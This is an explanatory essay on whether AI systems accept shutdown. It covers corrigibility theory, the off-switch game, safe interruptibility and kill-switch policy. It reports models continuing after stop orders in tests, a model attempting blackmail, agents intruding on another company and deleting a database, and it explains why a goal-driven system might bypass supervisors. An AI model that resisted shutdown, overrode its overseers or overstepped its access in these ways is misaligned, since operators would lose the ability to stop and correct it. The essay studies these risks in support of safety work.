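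OpenAI could apply the same reasoning to its 30-minute rule, under which agents may currently continue while staff investigate a severe alert. Pausing a test of cyberattack skills for half an hour uses some computing time, but an undetected intrusion could do far more harm to another company in that time. The software should pause such a test as soon as the alert appears, and staff should use the 30 minutes to decide whether it can safely resume.

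## Would a capable AI system let itself be switched off?

Software that pauses an agent as soon as an alert appears works only if the agent can't interfere with it. Stops that act on the running program, the credentials or the power supply don't need the model's cooperation, but engineers can make mistakes in building them, which a capable system may exploit. A system that accepts being stopped gives some protection against such mistakes. Someone who can only type "stop" into a conversation relies entirely on the system accepting it.

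Corrigibility is a system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating anyone. Nate Soares and colleagues popularized the term in 2015, describing a system that "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention" (quoted in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, 2020). *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out their requirements in full. The system should tolerate or help attempts to alter it or turn it off, and should not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It should also tend to repair safety measures that break, and preserve people's ability to correct it as it changes.

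The philosopher Elliott Thornley asks for a system that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, tries neither to prevent nor to cause the press, and otherwise does its job competently. The difficulty is in combining acceptance of shutdown with useful work, since a system that did nothing would never resist being stopped.

### Why a goal can be a reason to avoid shutdown

The best-known argument that a capable system would resist shutdown doesn't assume any fear of death. It has four premises.

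1. The system chooses its actions by how well they serve a goal.
2. It can foresee that someone may shut it down, and that the goal would then go unmet.
3. It has some way of making the shutdown less likely.
4. Nothing else it aims at outweighs the benefit of carrying on.

If all four are true, the system will try to avoid shutdown. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's short version, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An agent with 59 invoices left to pay, or almost any other unfinished job, would have the same reason to keep running. Researchers therefore call self-preservation an instrumentally convergent goal, meaning one that helps with many final goals.

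The premise about goals fits some AI systems better than others. A language model learns mostly from human writing, and only later from rewards for finishing tasks, so it may not pursue any single goal consistently. But a system can learn to avoid an ending that nobody told it to avoid. Conitzer mentions an experiment with game-playing software that learned from curiosity. It avoided dying in the game because death, which only sent it back to the beginning, returned it to a place that had become too familiar.

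Leading models now have little trouble foreseeing a shutdown. In the test with the fictional company emails, Claude Sonnet 4.5 represented its coming shutdown before it had written a word. Engineers largely determine whether a system has any way to prevent a shutdown, and a good halt mechanism is meant to ensure that it has none.

Thorstad's main objection is that an agent may have competing aims. Staying on may help it reach one goal, but if it has also learned to respect what people want, it has a reason to stop when they ask. The argument therefore needs a further premise about which aims the agent has and how much weight each carries. He adds that a catastrophe would badly set back many goals, so an agent pursuing them would have a reason to accept a shutdown that prevented one.

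His objection is strong against the claim he addresses, that AI systems would resist shutdown even when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe. It is weaker against the claim that they would resist in ordinary situations. A clerk trying to stop a payments agent has a problem if the agent gives slightly more weight to finishing the job than to her order, even if it would never cause large-scale harm.

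Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar gave a mathematical argument in 2023, which Thorstad also examines, that a trained agent would probably resist shutdown. Training constrains only what an agent does in the situations it meets, so many different reward functions (rules that score each outcome) would fit that training equally well. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any of them. If one of these functions makes shutdown the best choice in some new situation, swapping two of its scores produces another that makes it better to keep running, provided the agent gives enough weight to the distant future. When there are many ways to keep running, only a small minority of the functions favour shutdown.

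Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these functions are equally likely. Models generalise, so one that has learned not to steal familiar things will probably not steal an unfamiliar one. Similarly, a model trained on enough shutdown requests may comply with unfamiliar ones, and Thorstad agrees that developers should include plenty in training.

### The off-switch game

A designer could also try to remove the incentive to resist. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that tries to do what is valuable to a person but is uncertain what that is. Let U be the value to the person of the action the robot is considering, where doing nothing is worth zero. The robot has three choices.

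- It can act at once, which is worth E[U], the average of U over all the possibilities as the robot estimates them.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can tell the person what it plans and wait for her to allow the action or switch the robot off.

A rational person who knows U allows the action if U is positive and switches the robot off if U is negative. Waiting then yields U in the good cases and zero in the bad ones, so its value is E[max(U, 0)]. The better of the other two choices is worth max(E[U], 0), and

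E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Waiting is therefore never worse, however confident the robot is. If the robot thinks the outcome could be either good or bad, waiting is strictly better, because the person's decision gives the robot new information.

People make mistakes, though. Suppose the payments agent is considering a payment that is worth +10 to the company with probability p. Otherwise, the account belongs to a fraudster and the payment is worth −10. The clerk checks each payment but makes the wrong decision with probability ε. Acting at once is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) on average, or 10(2p − 1). If the agent waits, the clerk approves a good payment with probability 1 − ε and a bad one with probability ε, so waiting is worth 10p(1 − ε) − 10(1 − p)ε on average, or 10(p − ε).

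When p is above one half, waiting is at least as good as acting only if ε ≤ 1 − p.

| Probability that the payment is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect clerk | Highest error rate at which waiting is still as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

The last column is worrying because it shows that as the agent gets better at judging payments, it has less to gain from the clerk's judgment and tolerates fewer of her mistakes. By this calculation, a highly capable system would have a reason to bypass almost any human supervisor.

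An agent's incentive to bypass a supervisor also depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. A clerk who approves every payment, good or bad, gives the agent no reason to bypass her, because waiting has the same result as acting. The testers in Anthropic's study, who approved most dangerous commands, were poor supervisors but would have given an agent little reason to evade them. A clerk who keeps stopping good payments gives the agent a reason to bypass her, and so would an automatic monitor with many false alarms, if the agent could learn how often it was wrong.

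Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more forgiving model of human error, in which the person allows the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)). If β is close to zero, she nearly always decides correctly, and if β is very large, her choice is nearly random. Between these extremes, she makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a machine should sometimes overrule a person. In their example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

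Making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem, because a robot with almost no idea of what people want will wait for permission but rarely propose anything useful. In the simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this loss of usefulness grew faster when the robot had more actions to choose from. The game assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of further information. If the robot could learn her preferences in some other way, it might have a reason to disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself.

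An AI system may also misjudge how often people err. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the game to people who aren't fully rational. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) object that this version treats an irrational person as someone who tries to make things worse for herself. They consider a more ordinary reason that a person might seem irrational, which is that she can't compare her options. Developers often train language models by having people choose between two answers. Someone who can't rank the two may choose differently on different days, and the model would learn from this that she is unreliable. In the payments example, it would overestimate ε and defer to her less. Letting people answer "I can't compare these" would help.

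Developers don't build today's language-model agents around an explicit estimate of U, so the game can't predict what they will do. It is useful because it shows that deference is worthwhile when a system is unsure of itself and has reason to trust the person's decisions.

### When the agent and the operator know different things

The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets the person and the assistant each know something the other doesn't. In its main example, a user wants to delete files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the deletion code is of an older or a newer type. All four combinations are equally likely, and switching the assistant off is worth 0.

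| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running the code, she learns nothing about the code from its question. She should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code would yield −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it would yield +2 on average. The policy's average payoff over both versions is 1.

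They do better if the assistant runs older code immediately and asks only about newer code. She can then infer from the question that the code is newer, so she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The average result is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4, or 1.75. So under the best joint policy, the assistant sometimes acts without asking a perfectly rational person who shares its interests.

Letting the assistant and the user communicate more does not always fix this. If the assistant can tell the user everything it has observed, always deferring to her is one of the best policies. But smaller improvements in communication can make the assistant defer less. Garber and colleagues prove that in some games, giving the assistant one more possible message changes its best behaviour from always deferring to almost never deferring. Giving the user more information can have a similar effect, because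 it may allow a better joint policy in which the assistant defers only in certain cases.

This result is awkward for designers of state displays because every display gives the operator only partial information. Garber and colleagues constructed their examples to prove that giving the operator more information can make an agent defer less, and they leave open how often this happens in practice. They also assume a single decision, a person who never errs, and advice that takes no time or effort to get. Still, a designer shouldn't assume that an agent will defer more just because its operator can see more. In this example, a rule that the agent must always ask before deleting files would sacrifice a little value, and many operators would happily accept that.

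### When the agent's uncertainty is wrong

An operator most needs the off switch when something has gone wrong inside the system, perhaps in the same calculation that was supposed to make it defer. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, made this objection with a small example. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general approach behind the off-switch game, in which a machine learns what a person values from what she does.)

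Carey's system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which it is and can tell the system what to do. But in 10% of cases a programmer has made a sign error, so the system calculates the bad outcome as +54 instead of −50. A faulty system takes the risky action whatever the person tells it, because it calculates both possible outcomes as better than 1. The error therefore leads to the −50 outcome in 5% of all cases, which lowers the average outcome by 2.5. The other cases add at most 1.9 to the average, so the person would be better off without the system.

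Adding a shutdown order doesn't help, because the faulty system calculates that it should ignore the order too. The system is uncertain about what the person values, as "The Off-Switch Game" recommends, but the person's actual values aren't among the possibilities it considers.

Hard-coding the system to shut down on command, whatever its calculations, does help. The person can then order the safe action first and a shutdown if the system disobeys, which gives an average result of 0.9. Carey concludes that safety should depend on one small, verified piece of software working correctly rather than on everything the system has learned about human values. The same reasoning supports keeping the stop control in software the system can't change. The problem returns if the system can avoid the situation where the hard-coded stop applies.

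Another approach is to compensate the system for shutting down. If the reward is large, the system will shut down even when it is working properly. If the reward exactly equals what the system would have gained by continuing, it is indifferent between continuing and shutting down. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists indifference as one of three approaches to shutdown, alongside uncertainty about goals and ignorance of the shutdown. But indifference is fragile, and in Carey's examples the system avoided the button for a trivial gain.

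### Learning from interruptions

A system can also learn by accident to avoid interruptions. Many AI systems learn by reinforcement, trying actions and coming to repeat those that earn the most reward. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) asked how to keep such a system from learning to prevent or seek interruptions by a human operator.

A hypothetical hospital delivery robot can choose between two routes. The first is a short corridor with a door at the end. Going through the door earns 10 points, but half the time a nurse stops the robot there and sends it back, which earns nothing. The second route is longer, has no nurses, and earns 7 points. Whether the robot learns to avoid the nurse depends on how it calculates the value of entering the corridor.

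- An algorithm called Sarsa uses the action that actually came next. Half of those actions earned 10 and half earned 0, so the corridor is worth 5, and the robot learns to take the longer route.
- An algorithm called Q-learning uses the best action that was available next, whether or not the robot took it. The corridor is worth 10, so the robot keeps using it and the nurse can keep stopping it.

After an action with reward r, Sarsa moves its estimate towards r + γQ(s′, a′), where s′ is the new situation, a′ is the next action and γ is the weight on future rewards. Q-learning replaces Q(s′, a′) with the maximum of Q(s′, a) over all available actions a. If the nurse forces the robot's next action, that action affects Sarsa's calculation but not Q-learning's.

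Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible in this sense and that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. *Interruptibility* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes the general idea as updating the system after an interruption as if it had received exactly the reward it expected, so that it learns nothing from the interruption.

The guarantee holds only if the robot gets through the door often enough to learn what is behind it. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that interruptions therefore can't take effect every time while the system is learning, although the share that do should eventually approach 100%. A hospital could accept failed interruptions in a simulator, but not in a corridor with patients.

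The choice of training algorithm also matters. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) notes that policy-gradient methods, which adjust a system's behaviour directly according to the rewards it receives, are not safely interruptible without modification. Developers commonly use these methods to train language models. If they counted every interrupted job as a failure, the training could reward a model for avoiding interruptions. They can instead leave interrupted jobs out of the score, or reward the model for stopping promptly.

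Even perfect safe interruptibility would not answer the instrumental argument. It prevents a system from learning to avoid interruptions by experiencing them. But a language model's training data includes descriptions of off switches, so the model can work out how being switched off would affect its task without ever having been interrupted.

### Thornley's theorems

Several of these proposals try to give a system the right preferences about being shut down. Elliott Thornley's theorems suggest that almost any preference about shutdown causes problems. In decision theory, a system "prefers" one outcome to another if it reliably chooses that outcome when both are available, whether or not it has feelings.

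Thornley considers an agent that can prevent its shutdown button from being pressed, leave the button alone, or press it. He assumes that the agent's choices are consistent in several standard ways. For example, the agent prefers A to C if it prefers A to B and B to C, and it plans ahead by predicting its own later choices. He also assumes that the agent cares only about results, so it has no objection to interfering with the button as such.

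Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button is not pressed will reliably prevent anyone from pressing it, while an agent with the opposite preference will press the button itself. Thornley's other main result, as Benavoli and colleagues summarise it, is that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. For example, an agent that can tell whether an invoice was paid properly will usually also have a preference between finishing the job and stopping now.

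Thorstad accepts the mathematics but questions how well it describes a real request to stop. When a clerk tells an agent to stop, the agent gains evidence that continuing may be harmful. An agent that cares about instructions also has a reason not to defy one, which contradicts the assumption that it is indifferent to interfering with the button. His example is a dog that would rather eat what it has found in the street but drops it when told to.

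This reply is fair if training has produced an agent that interprets the order correctly and cares about it. But Carey's faulty system also received the order and ignored it. Thornley argues that it would be difficult to train agents to dislike interfering with their buttons. The dispute is therefore about how reliable training is, which the theorems can't settle.

### An agent with no preference about how long it runs

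Thornley proposes giving the agent incomplete preferences, so that it doesn't rank some pairs of outcomes. This differs from considering them equally good. An extra dollar in pay would settle a choice between two jobs that someone considers equally good, but not a choice between lives she can't compare, such as those of a musician and a lawyer.

One proposal is to give an agent preferences only between runs of the same length. An agent that processes payments, for example, would prefer an hour with 40 correct payments to an hour with 30. It would have no preference between an hour with 40 and three hours with 100, so it would have no reason to resist being switched off to gain the extra two hours.

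Thorstad describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) tried this in small grid worlds, where a simulated agent collects coins and can lengthen the game by moving onto a button. They lowered the reward when the agent kept choosing games of the same length. The agents learned to choose short and long games about equally often, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in either.

Thorstad objects that this training makes the agent less useful. In one example, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent uses a button. An ordinary agent learns to extend the game and collect more coins. The agent trained this way ends about half its games early, and would do so even if the longer game contained a thousand extra coins. Thorstad calls the loss a safety tax and doubts that the evidence of shutdown resistance justifies it.

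This loss occurs only where the agent can affect how long it runs. If a company leaves that decision to its staff, the payments agent never has to choose between a short run and a long one, and the company loses nothing. But many ordinary actions affect the length of a run. A robot that charges its battery will run for longer, and a designer would not want it to choose at random whether to charge. The evidence from grid worlds is too limited to show how well a language-model agent would learn when to choose at random and when not to.

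### Ranking the shutdown order above everything else

Benavoli and colleagues keep the agent's preferences about shutdown but put them in a fixed order. Ordinary utilities add up, so a large enough task can outweigh an instruction. Suppose an agent gets 10 points for each correct payment and 1,000 points for obeying a stop. If more than 100 payments are left, it gains more by carrying on than by stopping. Increasing the points for obeying only raises that threshold.

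Benavoli and colleagues propose lexical priority, which works like alphabetical order, where the second letters of two words matter only if the first letters are the same. The agent would first compare two actions by whether they obey the shutdown instruction, and consider payments only if the actions tie, so no number of payments could outweigh the instruction. The preference also has to depend on what the person said, so that the agent prefers to stop if she said "shut down" and to continue if she said "stay on". The researchers admit that this simple rule would be hard for a system to learn from examples of people's choices.

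*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a different argument to reach a similar design. It proves that an agent maximising a single ordinary reward can't meet all the requirements of corrigibility across a broad class of situations, including some where the agent could alter its own rewards. The paper instead gives the agent several separate rewards and ranks the safety rewards above the task reward.

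A strict ranking can cause trouble when the agent is uncertain. If some further check would always make the agent slightly surer it had understood the latest instruction, a literal ranking puts that check ahead of any amount of work, and the agent might never get to a task such as paying an invoice. Designers would need to set a threshold for when the agent is sure enough, and choosing it brings back some of the weighing that the ranking was meant to remove. Training also has to produce the ranking correctly, and Carey's sign error could occur in the top priority as easily as anywhere else.

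### A system that aims to be shut down

Conitzer reverses the instrumental argument by giving the system the primary goal of being shut down. The system pursues its secondary goal, useful work, for as long as it can't reach the shutdown button.

1. The developer puts the system inside two sandboxes, one within the other, with a limited channel through which it can do its work.
2. The shutdown button is outside the inner sandbox but inside the outer one.
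3. The developer makes the outer sandbox as strong as possible. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any dangerous ability is enough to get out of it. For example, solving puzzles about how people think could open it, if the developer fears that the system might manipulate people.
4. A weak system can't reach the button, so it does the work.
5. A system with a dangerous ability reaches the button and shuts itself down.

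The button works without anyone having to notice the danger, like a boiler's safety valve, which opens when the pressure gets too high. That makes it attractive after the slow responses to the Hugging Face intrusion.

Conitzer shows that developers would never build a dangerous system this way if four assumptions are true. The first is that, for every dangerous ability, a weaker one is enough to leave the inner sandbox. The second is that developers test a system at that weaker level before they build a stronger one. The third is that this system goes straight to the button, and the fourth is that developers then stop making stronger systems.

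Perez objects that no engineer can guarantee the last of these, and Conitzer has the same worry. Developers might respond to a shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and trying again. OpenAI restarted its cyberattack tests in July 2026, two days after stopping them, which suggests the worry is realistic.

Giving an AI system the goal of being shut down can also go wrong. If an operator controls the button, the system has a reason to provoke her into pressing it, for instance by sending a few wrong payments. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes another failure. During training, a system may come to value the steps that lead towards shutdown as well as shutdown itself, which could give it a reason to stay on and repeat those steps indefinitely.

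Conitzer adds that people might come to depend on a system that worked well for years and then suddenly reached the button. He proposes using the idea alongside other safety measures, where it has some appeal. It would be a poor replacement for a stop control because it responds to how capable a system is, not to whether the system is currently making a mistake, such as paying the wrong supplier.

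### Do models resist shutdown in tests?

Both sides of this debate cite a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues more than any other. The researchers gave thirteen leading models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that moving on to the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

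In these runs, the models had instructions to complete the problems but none to accept a shutdown. When the user's message included an instruction to comply, the rate of shutdown resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when it was told that the shutdown should happen even if it interrupted the task, but fell to 2% when it was told that the shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

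Critics think the models were confused about which instruction to follow. Thorstad recounts that researchers at Google DeepMind repeated the experiment with three leading models and clearer instructions. None of the models resisted when the researchers told them how to let the shutdown happen. They also did not resist when told that the shutdown was meant to wipe them and replace them with a more capable model, which is hard to reconcile with a drive for self-preservation.

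Confusion is a good explanation for the runs without any instruction about shutdown, but it explains less well why Grok 4 continued in about two-thirds of runs after the instructions had settled the conflict. Benavoli and colleagues also mention that most models resisted more often when the instruction to accept shutdown was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. This should concern developers because the system prompt contains standing instructions that usually take precedence.

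Knowing whether a system is confused or disobedient is of limited comfort to an operator. Summer Yue had no time to draft an unambiguous order while her email was disappearing. But the remedy depends on the cause. Clearer instructions and more practice in training can correct a misunderstanding, while a system that understands the order and works against it needs stronger barriers around it.

Thorstad gives further reasons not to read too much into this study. It used one kind of task, continuing did no harm to anyone, and most of the thirteen models showed little resistance. But results from harmless mathematics problems are also weak evidence of how a model would behave if it had more to lose by stopping.

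### Newer models and requests to stop real work

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models in more ordinary conditions. They took records of agents doing programming work, cut each one off at ten points, inserted a request to stop and observed how a model continued. The tasks came from two standard sets of test problems, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions. With seven models and six wordings of the request, they ran 63,000 tests.

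The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask the running program to check whether the request carried the trusted operator's digital signature. On average, models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on the developers' sessions. Biyani and colleagues also ran smaller tests without the signature check. They planted 32 false stop requests per model in files and data that an agent would read while working, and the right response to these was to carry on.

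| Model | Did not stop, Terminal-Bench, with signature check | Did not stop, Terminal-Bench, without it | Did not stop, developers' sessions, with signature check | Stopped for a false request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 6.1% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 1.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 1.8% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 0% | 26 of 32 |
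| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 0% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 0% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 23.0% | 0% | 1 of 32 |

When models couldn't check who sent a stop request, those that stopped most readily for an operator also tended to stop for a stranger. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely ignored a real request but obeyed 26 of the 32 false ones. Claude Fable 5 ignored nearly all the false requests but also 23% of the real ones. Some apparent resistance is therefore caution about impostors, which a company would otherwise welcome.

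The instructions that included the signature check also named the trusted operator and gave the model an explicit way to stop, so the large improvement may not come from the signature itself. Either addition could have removed some confusion, as the clearer instructions did in Google DeepMind's experiment. On Terminal-Bench, the most common stated reason for not stopping was that the request looked suspicious, yet few of the models that gave this reason used the check.

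Doubt about who sent the request can't explain every failure to stop. In the developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the running program had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models' stated reason was to finish the task first. When told that a job had used 95% of its budget and must end at once, Kimi K3 responded, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". On SWE-bench, models failed to stop more often late in a job (1.2%) than at the beginning (0.3%). These results are roughly consistent with the instrumental argument, although a model's stated reason is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour.

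These rates are low, but if an operator sent a stop request to 700 agents that each ignored it 1.4% of the time, about ten would carry on. The rates apply only to programming jobs. Biyani and colleagues recorded how a model responded to a request, but did not test whether it would try to defeat a halt mechanism that was about to take effect.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail only when researchers suppressed its representations of the scenario as a test. A staged test can therefore make a model look safer than it is, or more dangerous if the researchers have left it no sensible way to both do its job and accept the shutdown. Basing tests on real developers' sessions helps somewhat, since outside judges found those scenarios harder to recognise as tests than scenarios built from standard problems.

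On the two sets of standard problems, most of the models that failed to stop requested another command without acknowledging the stop order, refusing it or asking for more time. An operator who waited for an explicit refusal would have missed most of these cases. A program that had stored the stop order would have rejected the command, whatever the model's reason for requesting it.

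## Should powerful AI systems have built-in shutdown at all?

In tests, current models usually stop when a trusted operator asks them to, and software outside the model can halt many of those that don't. Some security specialists, lawyers and policy analysts still argue that building shutdown into powerful AI systems, or requiring companies to build it, would do more harm than good. Most of them are responding to the AI Kill Switch Act, a July 2026 bill that would require American developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models and would let the government order a shutdown.

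### The argument for a stop

The bill's sponsor, Ted Lieu, is a Democratic congressman from California with a degree in computer science. In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) points out that societies build emergency stops into factories, subways and jet skis, and recall dangerous food, toys and cars. His argument, like most others for built-in shutdown, depends on four premises.

1. Powerful AI systems will sometimes do harm that nobody foresaw.
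2. Some of that harm continues until somebody stops it.
3. People, or software they have set up, can recognise some of it while it is happening.
4. The ability to stop a system costs less than the harm it averts.

Few critics dispute that unforeseen harm will occur. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, explains that nobody can reliably predict how a model will respond to new input, even if it closely resembles the model's training data. A system that behaved well in every test may therefore still misbehave in use. Lieu cites an agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April 2026 while trying to fix a credentials problem. He contrasts agents with his son, who would come home without milk if he had $4 and it cost $5, but would not rob a bank for the extra dollar.

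The argument assumes that harm continues over time and can be recognised. This is true only in some cases, but the argument doesn't need it to be true in all of them. The agents at Hugging Face kept working for days, and the company noticed them, but a false statement about someone may do its damage as soon as one person reads it.

Most of the objections concern the drawbacks of having a stop control. If the owner never uses it, the only direct cost is the money spent on building and maintaining it. The larger drawbacks come from how others respond to it. Attackers or officials may trigger it, companies may neglect other precautions because they have it, and a capable system may behave differently because it expects to be switched off.

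The argument also does not support everything the bill would require. A company that can halt its own payments agent has built-in shutdown, whether or not any official can order the model offline for everyone. An objection to giving the government that power may not apply to the company's control over its own agent.

### A target for attackers

CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* calls a mandatory kill switch a backdoor, a weakness that engineers build in deliberately and attackers then try to exploit. Its main example is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt phone calls and data while guaranteeing the government access. In 1994 a researcher found a serious flaw in the chip.

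The comparison between the Clipper Chip and an AI kill switch is weaker than it looks. CyberScoop says the chip's flaw let unauthorised parties exploit the backdoor, but the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the encryption and disable the government's access. His finding is a better warning that the targets of a control may evade it than that outsiders may seize it. CyberScoop also acknowledges that the Clipper Chip endangered secrecy, while a kill switch endangers availability.

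Built-in shutdown still puts availability at risk. Someone who took control of the switch for a popular model could take down thousands of services at once, or demand money not to. Slashdot reports that researchers discussing remote cut-offs for AI chips in 2024 warned that criminals might target the cut-offs.

A built-in stop adds little to the risk of an intruder shutting down a model that a developer runs on its own servers. The developer can already turn the model off, and so could an intruder with enough access to those servers. A built-in stop adds much more risk when it puts a remote switch where there was none, such as in chips or in copies of a model on customers' machines, because one stolen key might then stop every chip or copy.

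Designers can limit the damage from a misused stop switch by giving it no power except to halt the system. One operator should be able to stop one agent, while a stop that affects every customer should need several people's approval. Requiring approval makes the widest stop slower, but operators can use narrower stops in the meantime. The security objection is therefore a good reason to avoid a single switch for everything, but it doesn't justify leaving an individual agent, such as one that handles payments, without a switch.

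### Services that depend on the model

Shutting down a model also shuts down whatever depends on it. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* quotes Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio, who warns that companies' work could be disrupted overnight if someone triggered a switch too aggressively or without clear standards. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, adds that smaller companies are more likely to depend on the same few models. Both men sell security products, so they benefit when customers prepare for such events, but the risk is easy to believe. Perez notes that S.B. 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed, would have made developers consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

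An example with invented figures shows how much this affects the premise about cost. Suppose a hospital uses a model to sort referrals by urgency. Each year there is a 5% chance of a fault that would do $20 million of harm, and a stop control would prevent half of that harm. The control therefore prevents an expected $500,000 of harm a year. It costs $200,000 a year to maintain, and someone uses it by mistake once every five years.

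| Cost of one mistaken shutdown | Yearly cost of having the control | Worth having? |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $400,000 | Yes |
| $5 million, because nobody can sort referrals without the model | $1.2 million | No |
| $500,000, because the hospital has a fallback | $300,000, plus the cost of the fallback | Yes, if the fallback costs less than $200,000 a year |

A fallback system does the essential work while the main system is stopped. In a hospital, it could be another company's model, older software with fixed rules, or nurses with a paper checklist. The hospital probably needs a fallback even if its AI model has no stop control, because a network failure, its developer's bankruptcy or the model's retirement could also make the model unavailable.

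Barlet recommends that companies avoid depending on one provider. A second model helps if the first provider has an outage, but it may not help if a flaw in both models caused the shutdown, or if both run in the same data centre. Perez therefore calls for fallbacks that don't depend on AI. Nurses can sort referrals without AI, but they will do it slowly and badly if they haven't done it for three years. The hospital has to keep enough nurses in practice and decide in advance which referrals can wait.

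Guccione suggests that companies start by listing where they use AI models and what relies on them. According to ITPro, the software company Kiteworks surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks had forecast 60%.

### False assurance

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, worries that a required kill switch would make companies less careful. In a July 2026 Reason article, *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he warns of a "false baseline of safety", where companies meet the government's standard and stop there when they might otherwise have competed to be safer. If he is right, a mandatory switch could cause more harm than it prevents.

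There is some evidence that safety indicators can give false reassurance. Users of Microsoft's Magentic-UI became more confident in wrong answers when they saw green ticks, and a "kill switch installed" certificate could reassure a board of directors in the same way. CyberScoop points out that the draft bill exempts incidents during structured testing, which would make the reassurance more misleading. OpenAI was doing this kind of testing when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

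But Thierer's prediction assumes that companies would do better without a rule. Public documents for only 20 of 30 widely used agents described how a user could pause or stop them, and Kiteworks' survey suggests that customers rarely test such controls. Competition had not produced even a low common standard. Guccione thinks a requirement would let customers rely on controls they can verify instead of vendors' claims. That would be true only if the rule required results, such as a maximum stopping time in an unannounced drill. If it merely required a switch, a company could comply by installing one that nobody had tested.

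Thierer also objects that American law doesn't govern Chinese systems, so the rule could put American developers at a disadvantage. This concern is reasonable for obligations on developers, but it applies less to a deployer's stop controls, which act on the running program and its credentials wherever the model came from.

### Abuse by governments and owners

Thierer also worries that an official might use the switch to silence people. Reason compares the bill to a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which failed partly because of concerns that concentrating control of the internet in the government could threaten speech. People now use AI models to write, research and publish, so shutting one down could also threaten speech.

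Foreign customers have a related fear that Washington could turn off the American AI they use. CyberScoop asks which government would want to run American agents on those terms, and an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website reports that other governments are increasingly wary of Washington's control over American models. A private owner could also abuse a stop, for instance by cutting off a customer that had become a competitor.

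Lieu would reply that the power already exists. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models offline. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the law professor Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over advanced AI and no coherent rules for using it. Leaving the switch out of a model would not remove this power, because an official can still threaten the company that runs the servers.

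This reply answers only part of the objection. A switch that can cut off one country or one kind of use would make a justified order less damaging, but it would also make an unjustified order easier to issue, so officials might issue more of them. Whether a more selective switch leads to less abuse depends on who can challenge an order and how quickly, and engineers can't decide those things.

### Disasters that are too fast and systems that are too capable

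Nobody can recognise a disaster in time if it is over in seconds, but some fast disasters leave more time, as the WannaCry attack of May 2017 showed. WannaCry was a malicious program that copied itself from computer to computer and encrypted their files for ransom. Before encrypting anything, it checked for a particular web address. A security researcher found the address in the code and registered it, and this turned out to act as a kill switch.

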